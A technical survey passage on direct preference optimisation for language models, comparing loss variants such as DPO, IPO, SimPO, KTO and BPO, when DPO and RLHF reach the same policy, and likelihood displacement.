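Comparing values of $\beta$ across papers needs care because the same loss can be written with different constants. *3D-Properties* (2024) gives the IPO loss in a common form, which applies a squared loss to the difference in log-ratios with a target of $1/(2\eta)$. The target in the table's form is $1/\beta$, so an $\eta$ of 0.05 corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.1.

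Even in the same notation, one $\beta$ does not have the same effect under every loss. Near the start of training, when the margins are small,

$$f(u)\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,u+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,u^2.$$

The linear term favours larger margins, and the quadratic term limits them. The quadratic term's weight relative to the linear term is $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$, which is 0.5 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss. DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.2 therefore starts out like the squared loss with a $\beta$ of 0.1. The quadratic term restrains the policy only on the pairs in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF applies to the responses the policy generates.

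Tang and colleagues compared all six losses on summarisation, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth. They trained policies for 20,000 steps at many values of $\beta$ and tested them every 2,000 steps. For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks were similar in height and came at similar KL divergences. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best with $\beta$ around 1, and the others mostly did best around 10. In a separate comparison on 2,000 summaries, with a prompted PaLM 2 model as the judge, the losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of loss.

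### Variants that change the score

The hinge loss in the table is a tidied version of SLiC-HF. In the original, as *3D-Properties* gives it, the score is the policy's own log-probability and the reference policy does not appear:

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi(y_c\mid x)+\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big)-\eta\log\pi(y_c\mid x).$$

The last term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. It keeps raising that response's probability after the hinge part has reached zero.

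SimPO (simple preference optimisation) also drops the reference policy, so training needs no second model in memory. It scores each response by $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token, so long responses no longer get larger scores just for having more tokens. It then subtracts a fixed target from the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores before applying the logistic loss.

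This score can rank a pair differently from DPO's. In the worked example of the previous section, the policy's log-probabilities were −42 for the chosen response and −50 for the rejected one, and DPO's margin was 0.3 in favour of the chosen response. If the chosen response has 20 tokens and the rejected one 25, the averages per token are −2.1 and −2.0, so SimPO's score favours the rejected response. The scores can disagree because DPO measures how much training has changed the probability of each response, while SimPO uses only the current probabilities. The derivation from RLHF no longer applies to SimPO, because that derivation produces a log-ratio to the reference policy, which SimPO's score doesn't include.

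Another variant, f-DPO, keeps the reference policy but replaces the KL penalty with a different divergence. The score is then $\beta$ times an increasing function of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ other than the logarithm. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a family of losses that covers both kinds of change. One function transforms each probability ratio, and a second, which need only have a single valley, turns the difference between the transformed ratios into a loss.

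ODPO (DPO with an offset) is a direct method with a classification loss, but it still depends on an explicit reward model. *AMaPO* (2025) describes ODPO as setting each pair's margin to the difference between an external reward model's scores for the two responses.

### Labels on single responses

Chatbot users often rate a single answer "good" or "bad", and these ratings are cheaper to collect than comparisons. Each example then has one response and one label, which is closer to what most people mean by binary classification. But the offset $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels only when two responses to the same prompt are compared. A single implicit reward therefore has no natural cut-off between good and bad, and a method trained on single labels needs a baseline.

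KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) compares a response's implicit reward $\hat r$ with a baseline $b$, which estimates the average implicit reward over the current policy's own responses. That average equals $\beta$ times the current policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The loss is $\sigma(b-\hat r)$ for a good response and $\sigma(\hat r-b)$ for a bad one, with weights that let developers count the two kinds of label differently. The shape of the loss comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

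BCO (binary classifier optimisation) uses the logistic loss instead. Its baseline $\delta$ is halfway between the average implicit rewards of the good and bad responses. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\hat r-\delta)$ for a good response and $-\log\sigma(\delta-\hat r)$ for a bad one.

The worked example from the previous section shows why the baseline matters. The chosen response had an implicit reward of −0.2 and the rejected one −0.5, so a classifier with a cut-off at zero would label both bad. If these were the only two examples, BCO's baseline would be −0.35. Subtracting it would give scores of 0.15 and −0.15, and the classifier would label both responses correctly.

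Both baselines are the same for every prompt, but $\beta\log Z(x)$ varies by prompt. If annotators call a response good whenever its reward passes a fixed level, the correct cut-off for the implicit reward is that level minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which a single number can only approximate. The problem is worse when developers make single-response data by splitting pairs, because a rejected answer to an easy question may be better than the chosen answer to a hard one.

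Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, interpret these losses as estimates of the distance between the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. In their interpretation, KTO estimates total variation distance and BCO estimates Jensen-Shannon divergence. If scores could take any value, KTO's loss would be lowest with a score of plus infinity for responses more common among the preferred ones and minus infinity for those more common among the rejected ones. BCO's loss would be lowest when the score equals the log of the ratio of a response's frequency among the preferred responses to its frequency among the rejected ones. For a response three times as common among the preferred responses, that is $\log 3$, about 1.1. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, extend the idea to reinforcement learning by treating sampled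 responses with above-average reward as preferred and those with below-average reward as rejected.

### Classification as ratio estimation

A logistic classifier trained to distinguish samples from two distributions learns the log of the ratio between their densities, up to a constant. BCO's optimum is an example of this. Statisticians have long used classifiers, among other methods, to estimate such ratios.

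*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) applies this to pairs. The target ratio is the odds against the recorded choice. If judges prefer the chosen response 73% of the time, the odds against it are 0.27 to 0.73, or 0.37. The policy's estimate of these odds is $R_\theta=e^{-u}$, which is also 0.37 when the margin $u$ is 1. In this notation, the DPO loss is $\log(1+R_\theta)$.

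To compare the true ratio $R$ with the estimate, they use a Bregman divergence, the gap between a strictly convex function $h$ and its tangent:

$$h(R)-h(R_\theta)-h'(R_\theta)(R-R_\theta).$$

The gap is zero only if the two ratios are equal. Nobody knows $R$ for a given pair, but the loss needs only an average over the data. Weighting a pair by the odds against its label amounts to averaging over the same pairs with the labels reversed, and reversing a pair turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$. This gives a loss that developers can compute,

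$$h'(R_\theta)R_\theta-h(R_\theta)-h'(1/R_\theta).$$

Kim and colleagues call the method Bregman preference optimisation (BPO). One choice of $h$ gives DPO. With unlimited model capacity, every choice of $h$ has the same optimal policy, whereas the losses in Tang and colleagues' family are minimised at different margins.

The choice of $h$ determines which pairs get the most weight. Kim and colleagues recommend scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), which has a parameter $\lambda$ and is scaled so that its slope at a margin of 0 matches DPO's 0.5. At a margin of 3, DPO's slope has shrunk to 0.05. By their formula, SBA's slope there is 0.11 with $\lambda$ at −0.5, 0.26 with $\lambda$ at 0, and 1.12 with $\lambda$ at 0.5. With a positive $\lambda$, training eventually pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy already separates best, whereas the usual classification losses push least on those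 pairs. If judges are unanimous about a pair, the SBA loss also has no minimum. Even so, Kim and colleagues found that both win rate and variety improved up to a point as $\lambda$ rose from −0.5.

Kim and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge. The DPO model beat the dataset's preferred responses 48.5% of the time and the SBA model 57.0%, and SBA's output was more varied. On Reddit summaries, with a GPT-J model, the win rates were 47.0% for DPO and 61.0% for SBA. Tang and colleagues found that the losses perform alike, but they tuned $\beta$ for each loss, while Kim and colleagues used the same $\beta$, learning rate and batch size for all of them. Part of SBA's advantage may come from a setting that suited it better than DPO.

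For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the BPO paper compares BPO with published results for other methods on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Method | Score | Loss | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 26.0 | 22.3 |
| SLiC-HF | Log-probability | Hinge, plus supervised term | 33.9 | 29.3 |
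| KTO | Log-ratio minus baseline | Sigmoid, single responses | 34.1 | 27.3 |
| IPO | Log-ratio | Squared | 46.8 | 36.6 |
| DPO | Log-ratio | Logistic | 48.2 | 35.2 |
| SimPO | Average log-probability | Logistic with target margin | 53.7 | 36.5 |
| BPO | Average log-probability | SBA | 55.9 | 38.0 |

DPO and IPO use the same score with different losses, and their results are within 1.4 points of each other on both benchmarks. SLiC-HF, which also changes the score and adds a supervised term, does much worse. The BPO entry uses SimPO's score, and its new loss raised the AlpacaEval 2 result on Mistral-7B from 21.5% to 23.7%. With 805 prompts, sampling error could explain much of that 2.2-point gain. With DPO's score, BPO raised the result from 15.1% to 19.1%.

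*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ratio matching to individual tokens. At each position, it treats the chosen response's next token as preferred to the rejected response's, with Q-values as the scores. The two tokens follow different text, so the normalising terms do not cancel, and one version of the method trains a small extra network to estimate them. The method also has to assume that the preference between two whole responses holds at every position, even where the rejected response is good.

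Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, use ratio estimation to avoid a model of preferences altogether. Their method, DDRO, takes single responses labelled good or bad, and its target is the distribution $p^+$ of good responses. They assume that the reference policy wrote all the responses and that annotators call the same fraction $t$ of them good for every prompt. The reference policy is then a mixture,

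$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=t\,p^++(1-t)\,p^-,$$

with $p^-$ for the distribution of bad responses. Replacing $p^+$ with the policy in training and solving for $p^-/p^+$ gives the policy's estimate of that ratio:

$$g_\theta=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-t}{1-t}.$$

The loss is the logistic loss with $-\log g_\theta$ as the score. If half of all responses are good, and a response has probability 0.10 under the reference policy and 0.15 under the policy, then $g_\theta$ is $(0.10/0.15-0.5)/0.5$, or one third. The response is then three times as common among good responses as among bad ones.

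Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the error shrinks towards zero as the data grow, provided the model can represent $p^+$ and the ratios stay bounded. Their proof relies on the mixture assumption but makes no assumption about how preferences between two responses arise. Since the mixture assumption implies that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at least $t\,p^+$, the ideal policy can make no response more than $1/t$ times as likely as before, which is a doubling if half the responses are good. The target policy of DPO with a small $\beta$ involves far larger changes. DDRO is consistent for imitating the good responses, which is a different goal from maximising a reward.

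The proof covers the plain loss. Training with that loss produced sudden spikes in the gradient, so Higuchi and Suzuki passed each term through another function in their experiments to damp the spikes. The responses in their dataset, UltraFeedback, also came from a range of models other than the reference policy.

The DDRO paper tests the method on three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B. On paired data, which was split into single responses for DDRO, DDRO beat DPO on AlpacaEval for all four models, by 66.1% to 57.9% for the smallest and 59.7% to 55.6% for LLaMA. The two methods were within two points of each other on the other four benchmarks. On unpaired data, KTO beat DDRO on AlpacaEval by between 13.5 and 15.3 points, a gap the paper calls slight. DDRO beat KTO on truthfulness for every model, by 22% to 17% for LLaMA. Dropping the preference model evidently did little harm in these tests, but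 the results cannot confirm that consistency is the reason, because the data violate the mixture assumption.

### Accuracy and the size of the margin

"Reduces to classification" correctly describes the training loss of DPO and most of its relatives. Each example has a binary label, the policy's log-probabilities determine the score, and gradient descent minimizes a standard loss that compares the two. With the squared loss, the task could equally be called regression, since the margin has a target value. The Bradley-Terry model gives a reason to choose the logistic loss in particular, but neither name depends on it.

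A spam filter only has to sort messages correctly, but developers use a classifier trained on preferences to generate responses, nearly all of which appeared in no preference pair. Suppose a policy with $\beta$ at 0.1 has a margin of 0.001 on every pair. Its accuracy is 100%, but the odds of each chosen response over the rejected one are only 1% higher than under the reference policy, and no reader would notice a change in its writing. A noticeable change requires larger margins, and their size depends on the loss function, on $\beta$ and on how long training lasts.

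## When the direct and two-stage methods give the same policy

DPO's derivation starts from the judges' true reward, but developers have only limited labels, networks that can represent only some rewards or policies, and an imperfect optimiser. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods still produce the same policy from the same labels if both networks can represent the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum. Later work examines what happens when one of these conditions fails.

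### Maximum likelihood in two parameterisations

The proof uses the fact that, under maximum likelihood, the best-fitting model does not depend on how one writes its parameters. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times out of 10. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.7 for the probability of heads and 0.847 for the log-odds. Since $\sigma(0.847)=0.7$, both estimates describe the same coin.

Rewards and policies are likewise two ways of writing down preference probabilities. The first theorem leaves out the reference policy, sets $\beta$ to 1 and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which favours policies that spread their probability over many responses. The implicit reward of a policy is then just $\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Write $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ for the set of all such rewards that a class of policies $\Pi$ can produce, and assume that the reward model can represent exactly this set. The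 argument has three steps:

1. Reward-model training picks the reward in $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ that makes the labels most probable. Every reward in the set is the logarithm of some policy, so the result is $\log\hat\pi$ for some policy $\hat\pi$.
2. Direct training searches the same set with the same loss, so it also picks $\hat\pi$.
3. The second stage of RLHF maximises average reward plus entropy. The optimum is proportional to $e^{\log\hat\pi}$, which is $\hat\pi$ itself.

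Both methods maximise the same function of the same data, so they have the same set of optima even when several policies fit the labels equally well. This holds for any number of labels and any selection of responses, whether or not the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The second theorem restores the reference policy, so DPO's implicit reward is $\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When the policy class is limited, this formula may produce different rewards than $\log\pi$ does. For instance, if the class contains only $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and one other policy, DPO can represent a constant reward, but $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ contains one only if one of the two policies is uniform. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that $\Pi$ contains the policies that fit the labels best out of all possible policies, both with and without the reference policy in the formula. Under this assumption, if the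 best-fitting reward is $\log\hat\pi$, both methods arrive at a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\hat\pi$.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that this extra assumption is avoidable. If the reward model's class matches the set of rewards $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ that DPO can represent, both methods learn the same reward. As shown earlier, the second stage of RLHF returns the DPO policy when run on that policy's implicit reward, so both methods end with the same policy. This holds even if the shared set of rewards does not contain the true reward.

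The equivalence thus rests on these assumptions:

- Both methods use the same labels and the same loss, without any further penalty on the network's weights.
- The reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards, up to an offset for each prompt.
- Training finds the global optimum, both when fitting the labels and in the second stage of RLHF.
- The second stage uses the same reference policy and the same $\beta$ as DPO.
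- An optimum exists. If every label on a pair favours the same response, a larger margin always fits better, and neither method has a finite optimum.
- For Swamy and colleagues' second theorem only, the best-fitting policies belong to the policy class.

In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, online training with a reward model still beat offline DPO, although both used the same data, starting model and optimiser. At least one assumption must therefore fail in practice.

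### When one of the networks is too limited

Shi and colleagues drop the assumption that the two classes match, but keep exact optimisation and allow unlimited labels. They score each policy by the RLHF objective under the true reward.

Their main example has one prompt and three responses. A and B are equally good, and C is worse. Let the rewards be 1, 1 and 0, let the reference policy give each response a probability of one third, and set $\beta$ to 0.1. The best policy splits nearly all its probability equally between A and B, and its objective value is 0.959.

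Now suppose the policy network is limited so that the log-ratio it gives C, before normalisation, is always the average of those it gives A and B. This could happen if its internal features for C lay halfway between those for A and B. The reward model has no such limitation, so RLHF learns the true rewards and then looks for the best policy the network can represent. That policy writes A almost every time and C very rarely, and its objective is 0.890. A policy that favours B in the same way is just as good.

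DPO does much worse. To put A above C, the policy has to put B below C by the same amount. Fitting one comparison better means fitting the other worse, so the loss is lowest when the policy does not change. DPO therefore returns the reference policy, which writes C a third of the time and has an objective of 0.667. It would return the same policy even if C were far worse than A and B.

The difference arises because the second stage of RLHF minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, as in the derivation of $\pi^*$, even when the class of policies is limited. This divergence is an average over responses sampled from $\pi$, so giving a good response too little probability raises the divergence only slightly if the policy can produce another good response. RLHF can therefore give B very little probability. DPO, however, has to predict every kind of comparison in the data, including those that involve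 responses the final policy would hardly ever produce.

If the reward model is restricted instead, the results are reversed. The best-fitting reward is the same for all three responses, so the second stage of RLHF has nothing to optimise and returns the reference policy. DPO, with an unrestricted policy, finds the optimum.

| Reward model | Policy | Better method | RLHF objective | DPO objective |
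|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Equal | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Unrestricted | Limited | RLHF | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Limited | Unrestricted | DPO | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Limited | Limited in the same way | Equal | 0.667 | 0.667 |

In the two middle rows, the method named is never worse than the other. When both networks are too limited and one can represent more rewards than the other, either method can do better. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the reward model can represent only a single reward function, which wrongly ranks B below C. It predicts the labels worse than a constant reward would, yet the resulting policy has an objective of 0.729, compared with DPO's 0.667, because favouring A happens to make C rarer. In another example, a more flexible reward model makes RLHF worse than DPO, but only by about five millionths. These examples prove that there is no general ranking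 in this case, but they don't show how large the differences are in practice.

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be too limited. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy has to choose each token based on what is likely to follow. Suppose a good ending has a reward of 1 and any other ending has a reward of 0, and the reference policy reaches a good ending 90% of the time after one opening token and 10% of the time after another. With $\beta$ at 1, the first token has a value of $\log(0.9e+0.1)=0.93$ and the second $\log(0.1e+0.9)=0.16$, so the optimal policy has to raise the log-odds of the first over the second by 0.78. The policy must therefore learn how the reference policy tends to continue as well as what the judges like. This would help explain why OpenAI could use a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train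 a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy.

Fresh responses do not reliably solve the problem. In a version of the three-response example with a limited policy, online DPO converged to the same poor policy as offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective. In another version, where both networks had the same limitation and A was better than B, online DPO beat both offline DPO and RLHF. Shi and colleagues calculated both results numerically.

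The paper also tests its predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. The policy was limited by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. As predicted, RLHF did better with the limited policy and online DPO did better with the limited reward model. With both limited, RLHF did worse. The comparison with a limited reward model was not quite even, because online DPO, as the paper defines it, uses labels from the true reward, while RLHF relied on the limited reward model.

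### What DPO converges to when no policy fits

With unlimited labels, the average DPO loss on a pair equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the judges' preference probabilities and the policy's predictions. DPO therefore converges to the policy in its class with the smallest average divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some policy in the class matches the judges' probabilities on every pair, all the divergences can be zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the weights help determine which reward DPO learns.

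Statisticians call a model misspecified when its class does not contain the truth. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* applies the term to DPO with a limited policy. Shi and colleagues describe the paper's approach as a geometric characterisation of the problem.

The three-response example shows how much the frequencies can matter. Keep the limited policy, the uniform reference policy and a $\beta$ of 0.1, but let the rewards be 1 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. Suppose 90% of the comparisons are between A and C, and 10% are between B and C. Let $u$ be the margin of A over C, so that the margin of B over C is $-u$. The loss is lowest when

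$$\sigma(u)=0.9\,\sigma(1)+0.1\,\sigma(-3)=0.663,$$

which gives a margin of 0.675 in favour of A. Dividing by $\beta$ gives a log-ratio difference of 6.75, so the policy writes A more than 99.8% of the time and almost never writes B, the best response. Its average reward is 1.00, compared with 1.33 for the reference policy. Training on unlimited and unbiased labels has made the policy worse.

A reward model without the limitation would learn the correct reward differences from the same labels, however often each kind of comparison appears, as long as both do. RLHF would then produce the best policy in the class, which writes B almost every time. So if the policy is too limited, an explicit reward model can protect against an uneven choice of comparisons.

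### When labels are scarce and the reward is simple

Even if both networks can represent the right answer, they may need different amounts of data to learn it. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which each response has two tokens and each token is represented by a list of $d$ numerical features. The reward for the first token is sparse, meaning that it depends on only $k$ of these features, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$.

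A reward model can exploit sparsity with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and so drives the unnecessary ones to zero. The policy's weights for the first token must also reflect how the reference policy is likely to continue, which can depend on all the features, so they are not sparse. Assuming that the weights for the second token are already known, and measuring error as the average squared error in the reward differences on the labelled pairs, Shi and colleagues prove that with $n$ labels

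$$\text{error of the reward model}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}},\qquad \text{error of DPO}\gtrsim\frac{d}{n}.$$

Here $\lesssim$ and $\gtrsim$ leave out constants and minor factors. If only 10 of 10,000 features matter and there are 100,000 labels, the reward model's error is at most about 0.03, while DPO's is at least about 0.1.

However, DPO's bound shrinks faster as labels accumulate, and in this example the two bounds cross at about 1.1 million labels. Beyond that point, the theorem no longer shows that the reward model is more accurate. It doesn't show that DPO is more accurate either, because DPO's bound is only a minimum. The reward model's proven advantage therefore holds only when labels are scarce relative to the number of features.

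Swamy and colleagues' theorems hold for any number of labels, but they are compatible with this result because the $\ell_1$ penalty violates the first assumption on the list. A penalty on the weights depends on the parameterisation, unlike the best fit, since a reward that needs few weights in one parameterisation may need many in another. Weight decay and early stopping also depend on the parameterisation, so in practice the two methods can differ even without an explicit sparsity penalty. But Shi and colleagues also point out that if a linear reward model and a policy use the same features of whole responses, they have the same optimal weights and need the same number of labels.

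In a small test, GPT-2 Large was trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs, once with DPO and once as an explicit reward model. All the models classified at least 85% of their training pairs correctly. With fewer pairs, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward, whether the labels marked the better response or the safer one. The test supports the prediction that DPO needs more data, but it can't confirm that sparsity is the reason.

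### Whether the optimal policy must favour the chosen response

Yang and colleagues propose a condition that is missing from the list of assumptions. According to their main theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives every chosen response in the dataset a higher probability than the rejected response paired with it. The KL penalty can prevent this when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response.

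One can test the claim on a single pair. Write $\delta$ for the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, $\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi(y_r\mid x)$. Let $\delta$ be −5 under the reference policy, which makes the rejected response about 148 times as likely, and let the true reward difference be 1 and $\beta$ be 0.5. The RLHF optimum is

$$\delta^*=-5+\frac{1}{0.5}=-3.$$

The optimal policy still makes the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the chosen one, so Yang and colleagues' condition fails. According to their theorem, DPO should now be optimising something else.

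Under the Bradley-Terry model, when the first response's reward is 1 higher than the second's, judges prefer the first 73.1% of the time and the second 26.9%. The DPO margin is $0.5\,(\delta+5)$. The table gives the average loss for labels in these proportions and the loss when every label in the dataset favours the first response.

| Log-odds $\delta$ | Margin | Loss with 73.1% and 26.9% | Loss with one-sided labels |
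|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (reference policy) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −3 (RLHF optimum) | 1 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| −2 | 1.5 | 0.605 | 0.201 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.751 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.351 | 0.007 |

With labels in the Bradley-Terry proportions, the loss is lowest where the predicted probability $\sigma(0.5\,(\delta+5))$ equals $\sigma(1)$. This gives $\delta = -3$, which is also the RLHF optimum. The reference policy's log-odds shift both optima equally, so their sign doesn't affect whether the optima match. The claimed condition is therefore not necessary for the two methods to have the same optimum on the true preference distribution.

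The proof in Yang and colleagues' appendix reaches a different answer because it uses one-sided labels. It starts from the RLHF optimum, moves some probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, and shows that the loss on that pair falls. In the example, moving from −3 to −2 reduces the one-sided loss from 0.313 to 0.201. But the calculation omits the judges who preferred the other response. When their labels, 26.9% of the total, are included, the same move raises the loss from 0.582 to 0.605.

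This step of the proof also does not depend on the condition failing. The loss on one-sided labels falls just as much if the reference policy already favours the chosen response. If $\delta$ were +5 under the reference policy, the RLHF optimum would be 7, and one-sided labels would still make DPO increase $\delta$ past that value without limit. By the same reasoning, the methods would differ even when the condition holds, which contradicts the theorem. In the other half of the proof, Yang and colleagues argue that the methods agree when the condition holds. They treat the RLHF optimum as the maximum-likelihood solution, which is correct only if the labels include both outcomes in the right proportions.

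The appendix by Yang and colleagues gives two different optima for DPO. In a clarification, they accept that DPO's algebraic substitution holds whatever the sign of $\delta$, but they place DPO's optimum at infinity. In a later proof about the replacement method they propose, they give DPO's optimum as the reference log-odds plus $1/\beta$ times the reward difference, which is the RLHF optimum.

The objection is therefore about finite, one-sided labels. Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so this is a practical concern, but it is not specific to DPO. An explicit reward model fitted to the same one-sided label would also increase the reward difference without limit, and a policy optimised against that reward would shift accordingly. The theorem compares DPO trained on such labels with RLHF given the true reward, which would not be available in practice.

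Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO training may stall before the chosen response becomes the more likely one, because the weight on a pair in the gradient shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The farther the policy has to move, the more the weight shrinks. In the example, it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.08 when the two responses are equally likely. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and reference log-odds of −47, it falls to 0.009. Training could well stall in such a case, but the RLHF optimum may also lie short of that point, so stalling there does not by itself mean that DPO departs from RLHF.

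Reference log-odds of that size are common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a standard preference dataset, Yang and colleagues report that the log-odds have a standard deviation of 46.7, and they count 45.5% of pairs as violating their condition. The average reward difference divided by $\beta$ was 0.20. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the average reward difference is 0.02, so under the Bradley-Terry model judges would be choosing almost at random. The reward scores were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the 45.5% mostly reflects how often the reference policy gives the chosen response a lower probability.

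A lower probability does not necessarily mean that the reference policy is misaligned, since long responses are less probable than short ones. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 200-token response has a log-probability of −44.6 and a 20-token response has one of −4.5. A policy that usually writes long, careful answers may therefore give any one of them a lower probability than a short, bad answer.

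The proposed replacement, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts an extra amount from the DPO margin so that training pushes the chosen response further up. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's length-adjusted win rate was 26.6% and DPO's was 25.1%. The gap was much larger when Yang and colleagues spoiled the reference policy by first fine-tuning it on rejected responses. CPO then scored between 24.3% and 27.6%, and DPO between 15.5% and 17.2%. These results suggest that DPO depends heavily on a good reference policy and that an added margin can compensate for a bad one. But Yang and colleagues did not train a policy with RLHF from the same spoiled starting point, so the experiment can't show whether RLHF would have done better.

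## What a low classification loss leaves undetermined

Under certain conditions, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, but developers stop training at a policy with a low loss, not at the exact optimum. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities a policy assigns to the responses in the dataset, so policies that generate very different text can have exactly the same loss.

### Three responses and one comparison

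Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A judge has compared two of them, and nobody has judged the third. With $\beta$ at 1, policies P, Q and R in the table fit the judge's choice equally well.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | Margin | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| P | 0.727 | 0.073 | 0.200 | 2.30 | 0.095 | 0.31 |
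| Q | 0.400 | 0.040 | 0.560 | 2.30 | 0.095 | 0.48 |
| R | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.890 | 2.30 | 0.095 | 1.15 |

For R, the log-ratio is $\log(0.1/0.4)=-1.386$ for the chosen response and $\log(0.01/0.4)=-3.689$ for the rejected one. The margin is 2.30 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(2.30)=0.095$, yet R produces the unseen response 89% of the time. The loss here depends only on the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, which is ten for all three policies.

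Training an explicit reward model on this comparison also leaves its score for the unseen response undetermined. R's implicit reward is 2.88 higher for the unseen response than for the chosen one. A reward network could give the same scores and still be consistent with the label, and the second stage of RLHF would then produce R.

The policy DPO reaches depends on the network. If every response had its own logit, training would raise the chosen response's logit, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the third's unchanged. At a margin of 2.30, the chosen, rejected and third responses would have probabilities of 0.795, 0.080 and 0.126, making the chosen response almost twice as likely as before. But in a language model all responses depend on the same weights, so an update meant for two of them also changes the others.

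### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. They call this likelihood displacement because the lost probability has to go to other responses.

Their analysis starts with responses of one token. A language model computes the logit of token $v$ as the inner product of its internal state $h$ and a vector $w_v$ that belongs to the token. To increase the margin, training moves $h$ in the direction $w_c-w_r$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. This changes the logit of every token $v$ in proportion to

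$$w_v\cdot(w_c-w_r).$$

Suppose the vectors have a single entry, which measures how negative a word is, and that training teaches the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The direction is then $1-2=-1$, away from negative words in general:

| Token | Vector | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 1 | 0.70 | −1 | 0.46 |
| Never (rejected) | 2 | 0.20 | −2 | 0.05 |
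| Yes | −1 | 0.10 | +1 | 0.49 |

With $\beta$ at 1, the margin has risen from 0 to 1 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, but the most likely answer is now "Yes". The example ignores the changes that training also makes to the vectors. Displacement is stronger when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, and when the vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one.

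Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of that lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

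Another experiment tried to use DPO to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model identified the refusals, which were ranked above other answers, and a reward model broke ties. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell instead, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

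For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another. The models had written these answers themselves, so text from another model can't be the cause. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, also reduced the refusal rate.

To find the responsible pairs, Razin and colleagues propose the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's internal states over the positions of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

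$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2.$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Computing it takes one pass over the data and no training. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs with low, middling and high scores. The higher a group's scores, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this fall.

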